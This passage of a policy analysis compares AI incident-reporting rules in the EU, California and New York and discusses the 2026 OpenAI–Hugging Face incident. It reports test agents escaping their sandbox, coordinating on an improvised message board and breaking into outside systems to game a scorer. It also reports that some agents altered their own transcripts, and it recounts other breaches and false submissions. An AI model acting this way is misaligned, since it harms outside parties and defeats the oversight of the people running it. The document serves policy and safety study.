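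All four require something to have gone wrong already, so near misses don't count. If the hospital's agent cancels the insulin order and a patient becomes seriously ill, that is a serious incident, even though the agent harmed the patient only indirectly. If the van still leaves on time, the agent's use of the pharmacist's password is not a serious incident, however alarming it may be.

The definition fits some frontier risks badly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release, lists loss of control among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. Yet a model that escapes its developer's control without doing damage causes none of the four outcomes in the definition. Under the American federal guidance, the same event would count as a control incident. The European definition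 is broader in another respect, because it includes breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool.

### Deadlines and the contents of a report

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days.

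The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's introductory page, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that doesn't follow the Code has to satisfy the Commission another way.

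The Code's deadlines, in the version published in July 2025, largely match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk systems.

| Outcome | Most capable models, under the Code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
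| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category is the Code's most important addition because it covers events, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, that might not cause any of the four outcomes in the Act's definition.

A first report under the Code gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the events that led to it, the model involved and the company's response. An analysis of the cause can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

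Article 73 is stricter about evidence. A company may send an incomplete first report, but it must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This notification rule would be useful for frontier models too, since a developer's natural reaction to a dangerous failure is to retrain or replace the model as quickly as possible.

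These reports normally go to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. Since the Omnibus, many go to the AI Office instead when the same company made both the high-risk system and the model it is built on. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the country where the company or its representative is based. This puts more of the frontier developers' reports in one place, where officials can compare them.

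### Confidentiality under Article 78

Everything the AI Office receives under Article 55 falls under the confidentiality duty in Article 78. The duty binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act. It protects five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets
- the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits
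- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Officials can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under agreements that protect it, and the duty of confidentiality does not stop them from issuing warnings. Article 78 also requires them to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but old incident reports may still be useful. A report that seems closed in 2027 might be the first example of a pattern that nobody recognises until 2030.

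The Act does not require a public summary of these incidents. Articles 55, 73 and 78 contain no duty to publish individual reports, anonymised accounts or an annual total. The AI Office must publish certain enforcement decisions about AI systems it supervises directly, including the company's name and any penalty. The public might therefore learn of an incident that ends in a formal decision, but would not learn of one that the company reports promptly and fixes.

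The obvious criticism of keeping incident reports confidential is that people who use the models don't learn about the incidents. Developers don't learn much either, because each knows only about its own incidents and only the AI Office can see everyone's. A hospital choosing a model can't find out that another hospital's agent misused a password, and a researcher can't check whether failures are becoming more common.

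Even regulators may not be the first to learn of an incident. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. He objected that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026.

The Commission has said little publicly to defend the secrecy. In its press release, it promises to treat complaints and whistleblowers' reports confidentially but gives no reasons, though protecting whistleblowers needs little explanation. For incident reports, the closest thing to an official justification is the list of interests in Article 78. Most of these are good reasons to withhold particular details or delay publication. Officials can publish once an investigation ends, and they can remove the prompt that defeated a safeguard while still describing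 what the model did. Trade secrets can last much longer, but a sentence saying that an agent used a password without permission is unlikely to reveal one.

A better argument for publishing nothing is that so few companies are involved. If the Commission announced one death and two infrastructure failures in a year without naming the developers, journalists would quickly work out who was responsible for each. Developers might then put less in the reports they have to file, since the law can't easily force them to be candid. This is a reason to group incidents carefully, perhaps by publishing totals over several years. Article 78 doesn't seem to prevent the Commission from doing that now.

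## California and New York: confidential reports and anonymised summaries

California and New York also keep AI incident reports confidential, but unlike the EU, they require officials to write an annual summary. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect that same day, and its first summary is due a year later. New York will also publish a list of the largest developers.

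### What California counts as a critical safety incident

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a developer must report four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
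- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight.

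The first three kinds of event are reportable only if they cause harm, so only deception can be reportable as a near miss. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft in California, while the EU's Code of Practice requires a report within five days. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, the bill's sponsors responded to opponents by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

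In the pharmacy case, the agent's use of a saved password would not be reportable if the insulin arrived on time. If patients became ill, reporting would depend on whether the episode was a "loss of control", a term that SB 53 doesn't define. The company that developed the model would have to file the report, but it might never hear about the illness. The hospital could file a report as a member of the public but would not have to.

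According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the state found that one prominent case, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, did not meet the threshold. A high threshold spares officials the many trivial reports that the Frontier Model Forum worries about. But if a break-in at another company is too minor to report, the annual summary may contain very little.

### Four fields and two deadlines

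The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, runs the reporting system. SB 53 requires its form to cover only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

This record is thin. It has no separate fields for the model's name, the cause, the number of people harmed or the developer's response, which would help officials compare incidents. Europe's Code of Practice includes most of them. The office can presumably add questions, since the law sets a minimum. The fourth field is useful, however, because it can alert officials to an incident with a model the developer has never released.

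A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be the office, so the office might not hear about an emergency until two weeks after the police do.

The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. If it doesn't know the incident's cause after 15 days, the state's file might never include it. The European Code, by contrast, requires regular updates and a final report.

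A "large frontier developer" that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, in a lawsuit that only the state's Attorney General can bring. The term covers developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

Members of the public can use the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review every report from a developer, but they can choose which reports from the public to review.

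Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, only officials with a specific need to know can read the summaries.

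### Closed to records requests

Californians can normally request a state agency's documents under the California Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, the summaries about internal use and whistleblower reports. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify any such limit on public access, and they argued that publishing these documents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

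That is a good reason for a narrower exemption than the one they wrote. The exemption continues after the response to an incident has ended, and it covers every report in full, including passages that couldn't help anyone cause harm. They also didn't mention trade secrets in their justification, though companies are likely to care about those most. Lawmakers could have let officials release older reports with the dangerous passages redacted. But secrecy may encourage candour, which the state depends on heavily because the form is so short.

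Officials can share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they may still send the full report. The list of recipients leaves out other AI developers and the businesses that use their models, although they are often best placed to prevent a repeat.

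### California's annual summary

The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It has to leave out anything that would compromise one of these:

- a frontier developer's "trade secrets"
- a frontier developer's "cybersecurity"
- "public safety"
- "the national security of the United States"

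It must also leave out anything that another state or federal law prohibits it from including.

Officials therefore de-identify the incidents, combine them, and then remove whatever is still sensitive. SB 53 doesn't require them to say how much they removed or on which of the four grounds, and it doesn't assign an outsider to check. It also sets no minimum level of detail, so a summary giving only the total number of incidents would probably comply.

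The public won't learn from the summary which models pose a threat, as the California news organisation CalMatters points out. The summary could still show whether incidents are becoming more common and which of the four kinds occur, if the office breaks down its totals. But with so few developers, the companies may be easy to identify.

The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures. The report must protect the employees' confidentiality as well as the four interests above. If a company and one of its engineers report the same incident, it may appear in both summaries, and readers would have no way to tell that it was the same one.

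SB 53 sends the incident summary to the Legislature and the Governor and doesn't mention the public. California still has to publish the summary, because SB 53 requires the office to follow section 9795 of the Government Code, the state's general rule for reports to lawmakers. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795* requires a state agency that submits such a report to post it on its own website as well. This rule is in the California Legislature's *AB 1585* (2010), which the state's health care department (DHCS) cites in its *Reports to the Legislature Archive* as its reason for putting reports online.

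According to Counsel Stack's *California § 9795* (2026), each report must come with a summary of no more than one page, which the agency sends directly to every lawmaker. The public report could therefore be a few pages of totals, and lawmakers deciding whether to change the law may read only the summary.

A duty to publish a report does not guarantee that it will appear. According to Governing's *Most Reports Ordered by Legislature Go Missing*, which republished an analysis by CalMatters, California agencies filed only 138 of the 867 reports they owed lawmakers between 1 January and 9 December 2024, or 16%, and 68 of the 138 were late. Some agencies told CalMatters that they had finished their reports but filed them incorrectly, so the true record is somewhat better. A late first summary would still be normal for California. Readers can check whether it has been filed in the State of California's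 *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official list of agency reports with columns for the filing date and a link.

California can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with SB 53, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California. If the state designates such a rule, its annual summary could also omit incidents that a federal agency knows about.

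### How New York differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it much closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis. New York now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the official text of the reporting section, also has the same four fields, 24-hour rule for emergencies, exemption from public records requests and grounds for leaving information out of the annual summary. The main differences are these:

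| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Summaries about internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office accepts |
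| Reports under a federal rule | No copy required | Copy to the state at the same time |
| First annual summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Required for large developers |

New York's deadline is shorter and better designed. The 72 hours start once a developer has good grounds to think an incident has happened, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its internal investigation. However, early reports will contain more mistakes, and New York, like California, doesn't require corrections. New York also requires copies of federal reports, which closes the gap that could leave California's summary incomplete.

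New York's RAISE Act has no protections for employees who report dangers, whereas California's SB 53 does, according to another law firm's comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These protections matter for the accuracy of an incident file because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company failed to report an incident.

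New York's annual summary goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house of the legislature, and the senior members of two committees on technology. It must include the combined incident data, any other information the office considers relevant to frontier safety, and any changes to the law the office recommends. The reporting section doesn't require the office to publish the summary. But a journalist could probably get a copy through a records request, because the exemption from such requests covers the original reports and risk assessments and doesn't mention the summary.

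New York could also become more open without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* allows the office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about critical safety incidents. The office might, for example, require a developer to publish a short account of an incident once the developer has fixed the cause. California's agency has no comparable general power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

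### New York's register of developers

Before a large frontier developer can build, release or run a frontier model in New York, it has to give the new office a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428, requires the statement to include:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York State
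- its major owners
- names and contact details for three people who can answer questions from officials

A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has owned that much in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, so one with no majority shareholder would have no owners to name, even if it had named its current investors in its statement before going public.

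Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. They also share the cost of running the office. A developer that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. The Attorney General might be able to seek a much larger fine by arguing that the statement is one of the documents the Act requires a developer to transmit.

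Section 1428 makes the register partly public by requiring the office to publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without the contact details of their three representatives. It is unclear whether the office will also publish the addresses and owners. The section excludes only the contact details, which suggests that the office may publish the rest, but a list of company names alone would meet the requirement. The exemption from records requests doesn't mention disclosure statements, so a reader could try requesting the owners' names.

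The statement doesn't have to name any models, so New York's registry will list developers but not their systems. Someone who reads about a failure could confirm that the developer has registered but couldn't look up the model. The office can fix this itself, because section 1428 requires a statement to contain all the information the office asks for. Adding the names and release dates of publicly available models would reveal no secrets, since both states already make developers publish a report when they release a model.

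Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the office opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies the office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT will also oversee incident reporting. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act.

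DIGIT is still very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026. A small staff can keep a list of a few companies, but it is much harder for them to read incident reports closely enough to notice what a developer has left out.

### Redactions by the developers themselves

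Much of what the public learns under these laws comes from the companies. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

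Under SB 53, a developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the same rule.

Suppose a company's framework explains how it would detect someone copying its weights. The company could redact the technical details and add a note that the missing passage describes its alarm system and would help a thief. Readers would then know what was missing, and could object if another company had published the same information safely. The requirement to explain redactions is the best rule on sanitisation in either law, because readers have no basis for challenging an unexplained one.

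But the rule depends on the company's honesty. No official has to approve a redaction, and the company doesn't have to give the state the full text. It must keep that text for five years, but this helps only if an investigator asks for it in time. The company can also keep its explanation vague, because it has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that used security as an excuse to hide a bad test result might violate them. But they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

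A company can also avoid having to justify redactions by writing less. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and leaving a finding out of a summary isn't a redaction. For example, a company could test a model 40 times and publish a one-paragraph summary that omits most of what it learned.

Independent auditors could look at what the company left out. California dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with the audits beginning in 2028.

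Companies must explain why they delete material from their published frameworks, but this rule doesn't apply to the states' own annual summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services can leave out an entire incident on the same grounds companies use for deletions, without telling anyone. SB 53 doesn't prevent the office from following the companies' rule voluntarily, for instance by noting that it withheld the details of two incidents to protect public safety.

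### Advice on implementation

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead writer Scott Singer and eleven other contributors, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. In the report's view, the law trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report warns that California's approach will be shaped for years by early decisions, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to triage incident information by urgency. It also urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

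The advice on triage is especially relevant to the annual summary, which covers only incidents that officials have reviewed. If the Office of Emergency Services reads few of the public's reports, the summary will mostly contain what developers chose to file. But triage alone can't fix the shortage of information. The office can ask for more detail in each report, but developers have no duty to report events outside the four statutory categories. To collect those events, the office would need voluntary reports or a new law.

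After working on the report, Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will apply the law, so the report's advice has a good chance of being considered. Another contributor, Cuéllar, who helped propose a national registry in 2023, has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the state-commissioned report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters in December 2025 that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get. His group had found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents.

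The federal government could also challenge both laws. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws possible prime targets. If a court struck down the reporting duties, the summaries and New York's register could end too.

### Sharing confidential reports between states

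*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is mainly concerned about models that companies run internally, which can be more capable than their public products and sometimes have fewer safeguards. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator.

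New York's law suits this plan well because its office may choose to send both incident reports and the summaries about internal use to other government bodies. A regulator in a state with no frontier AI law could then learn about a dangerous model without building its own reporting system. Companies would have less reason to worry about filing the same reports in many states, although they might write less in them if more officials would read them.

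Confidentiality would be harder to guarantee, because New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public records law but can't exempt them from another state's. Before sending a report, its office would need to know whether the recipient could keep it secret.

California's SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but it doesn't list summaries about internal use among the documents they can share, or other states' governments among the recipients. California might therefore need to change its law before it could send New York an early warning about a model that no one outside the company has used, as New York could do for California.

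## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 and how the public learned of it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The AI laws of California and the EU didn't require either company to publish anything about it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and three researchers to whom OpenAI gave access, so OpenAI had a large influence on the public record.

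OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and some of the tasks it set were impossible. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got onto the internet anyway, traded notes on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network, and entered Hugging Face's systems looking for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post of 26 August, reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers.

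| Moment | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Occurrence | 11–13 July |
| Detection | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, which didn't yet know whose agents they were; 21 July by OpenAI |

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It then announced the attack publicly, four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face who the attacker was. Between the two disclosures, on 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

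OpenAI's detection date depends on what counts as detection. The company gives 19 July, when an alert about its own network set off the investigation. But in late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to agents in a test. They decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a registry had only one field for the detection date, a company could enter 19 July and leave out nearly eight weeks of warnings. The ambiguity also matters legally, because California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery.

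### Three public accounts

Hugging Face published the first account of the incident, though it knew the least about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company reported finding no tampering with the public models on its platform, but said it didn't know, among other things, which model was behind the agents or whether the attack had touched customers' data. It gave only an outline of the weakness the agents had used, and did so after fixing it.

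In the statement, Hugging Face also advised other companies to have an open-weight model ready for analysing attacks. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. An annual total of the kind California may publish would not include this advice.

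Hugging Face followed up with a technical account in late July. Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI released its account in stages. In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" were involved but did not say whether others were. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, citing Bloomberg, put the number of models at three. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name.

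In its full technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI attributes the intrusion to two models, gives a day-by-day chronology that includes the missed warnings, and describes the software flaws in detail. OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes the flawed software on OpenAI's network, about those flaws and worked with the company on fixes.

The report is less open about other companies. It names Modal, a cloud platform on which the agents took over a customer's application, but calls another affected service "Organization 1". It also describes what that service does, which probably leaves a fairly short list of candidates. This is weak de-identification, and readers can't tell why only one of the companies got a pseudonym. OpenAI also left its handling of early warnings to a separate review, though it conceded that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

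The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three outsiders found over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

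Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first wrote, in July, that the models were after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Some agents had also tampered with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated showed, in some places, a different command from the one the agent had run. The tampering was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer rather than people. But it is a serious problem for any incident file, because a company that reports honestly from its logs can still give a false account.

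OpenAI set limits on the investigation. The investigators mostly studied 7 to 13 July, and their terms excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. Fortune (2026) also noted the narrow window. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the work.

The report's handling of redactions is worth copying. It opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The people who gave that assurance had seen the full material, whereas under the California and New York laws a company explains its own redactions and nobody checks them. But their assurance can't cover the questions that OpenAI ruled out before they started, including the most important one for accountability, which is what the company did about the warnings in May and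 June.

### Why California didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) work through the law's four categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of them require a kind of harm that the break-in didn't cause, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents might have deceived OpenAI in a way that the law covers, but they doubt that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since the break-in was far from causing mass injury.

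They wrote in July, before anyone had published evidence that agents altered their own transcripts. That evidence makes deception easier to show, although the target was a scorer, but it does little to establish the catastrophe condition. It also illustrates their main criticism of the law. A developer has to determine whether a model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help officials determine those things.

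OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it probably wouldn't cover an agent that files a false report through a public web form, because the agent wouldn't need to get past any security.

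### What the EU learned

OpenAI notified EU authorities, as GovAI notes, but accounts of the timing conflict. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official telling reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. That contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the attack from a blog post. If the official is right, OpenAI can't have given much warning, since it linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day.

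Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack arguably caused none of the outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and that the Commission guidance adding cybersecurity breaches to that definition isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

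In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

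Officials have said little publicly to explain that judgement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These topics suggest that officials wanted to know how well the companies' controls worked, a question OpenAI had excluded from the METR and Redwood investigation. It isn't clear whether these requests were among those the AI Office sent to more than 30 companies on 24 August. If they were, officials reached their judgement two days before OpenAI's technical report appeared.

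OpenAI's other dealings with the AI Office show how much discretion a vague reporting threshold gives a company. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a separate case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki case met the legal definition. He points out that under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky for a company to file in doubtful cases. Yet a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The number of reports in the AI Office's files therefore depends on how OpenAI interprets the law as well as on how its agents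 behave.

### Later cases

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of detecting the problem, but Hugging Face had already found the attack, published it and kept logs to compare. When the owner of a system hasn't noticed an incident, the developer decides when to disclose it, and the delays have been much longer.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). But the company didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. The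 government announced the breach on 24 September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay also affects how to read OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, because when the company published it on 26 August, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks and the Australian agency still hadn't heard about it.

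The public has an unusually full record of this case because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them in November. They show delays by both the government and OpenAI. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so both sides were thinking about publication before any rule required it.

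Google's case is the least well documented. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic disclosed two smaller cases in October, both described by Hoefer. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and over May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. The other case was the false tip to the Philadelphia police, who complained about a delay of roughly two months. For the three cases with fairly complete dates, the gaps were:

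| Case | Occurrence to developer's detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | About two months | A week or two | Days |

These gaps have different causes, so a single reporting deadline won't close them all. The length of the first gap depends on how well a company monitors its agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search billions of old test and training runs. A deadline that starts at detection would not have shortened the first 55 days, but it could have removed most of the next 29.

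OpenAI's August post includes a new internal rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause an agent's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have stopped the test if it had been in place on 27 June. But the post doesn't set a similar deadline for notifying the owner of a system its agents have entered. Australia's experience suggests that such a deadline should also specify whom to notify, because a company could otherwise meet it by emailing a public inbox.

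### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its brief of 18 September, GovAI argues that existing rules are inadequate because companies may not have to report incidents like these, and other developers may not learn from the reports that do exist. The EU, for instance, doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons. Most of GovAI's seven recommendations address something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case.

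| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
| --- | --- |
| Make near misses reportable | Officials could have heard about the agents' internet access in May or June |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The law would clearly apply to a model that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have limited the dates and topics |
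| Require more reliable ways to attribute agents | Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI's agents itself |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators would know which records to expect |
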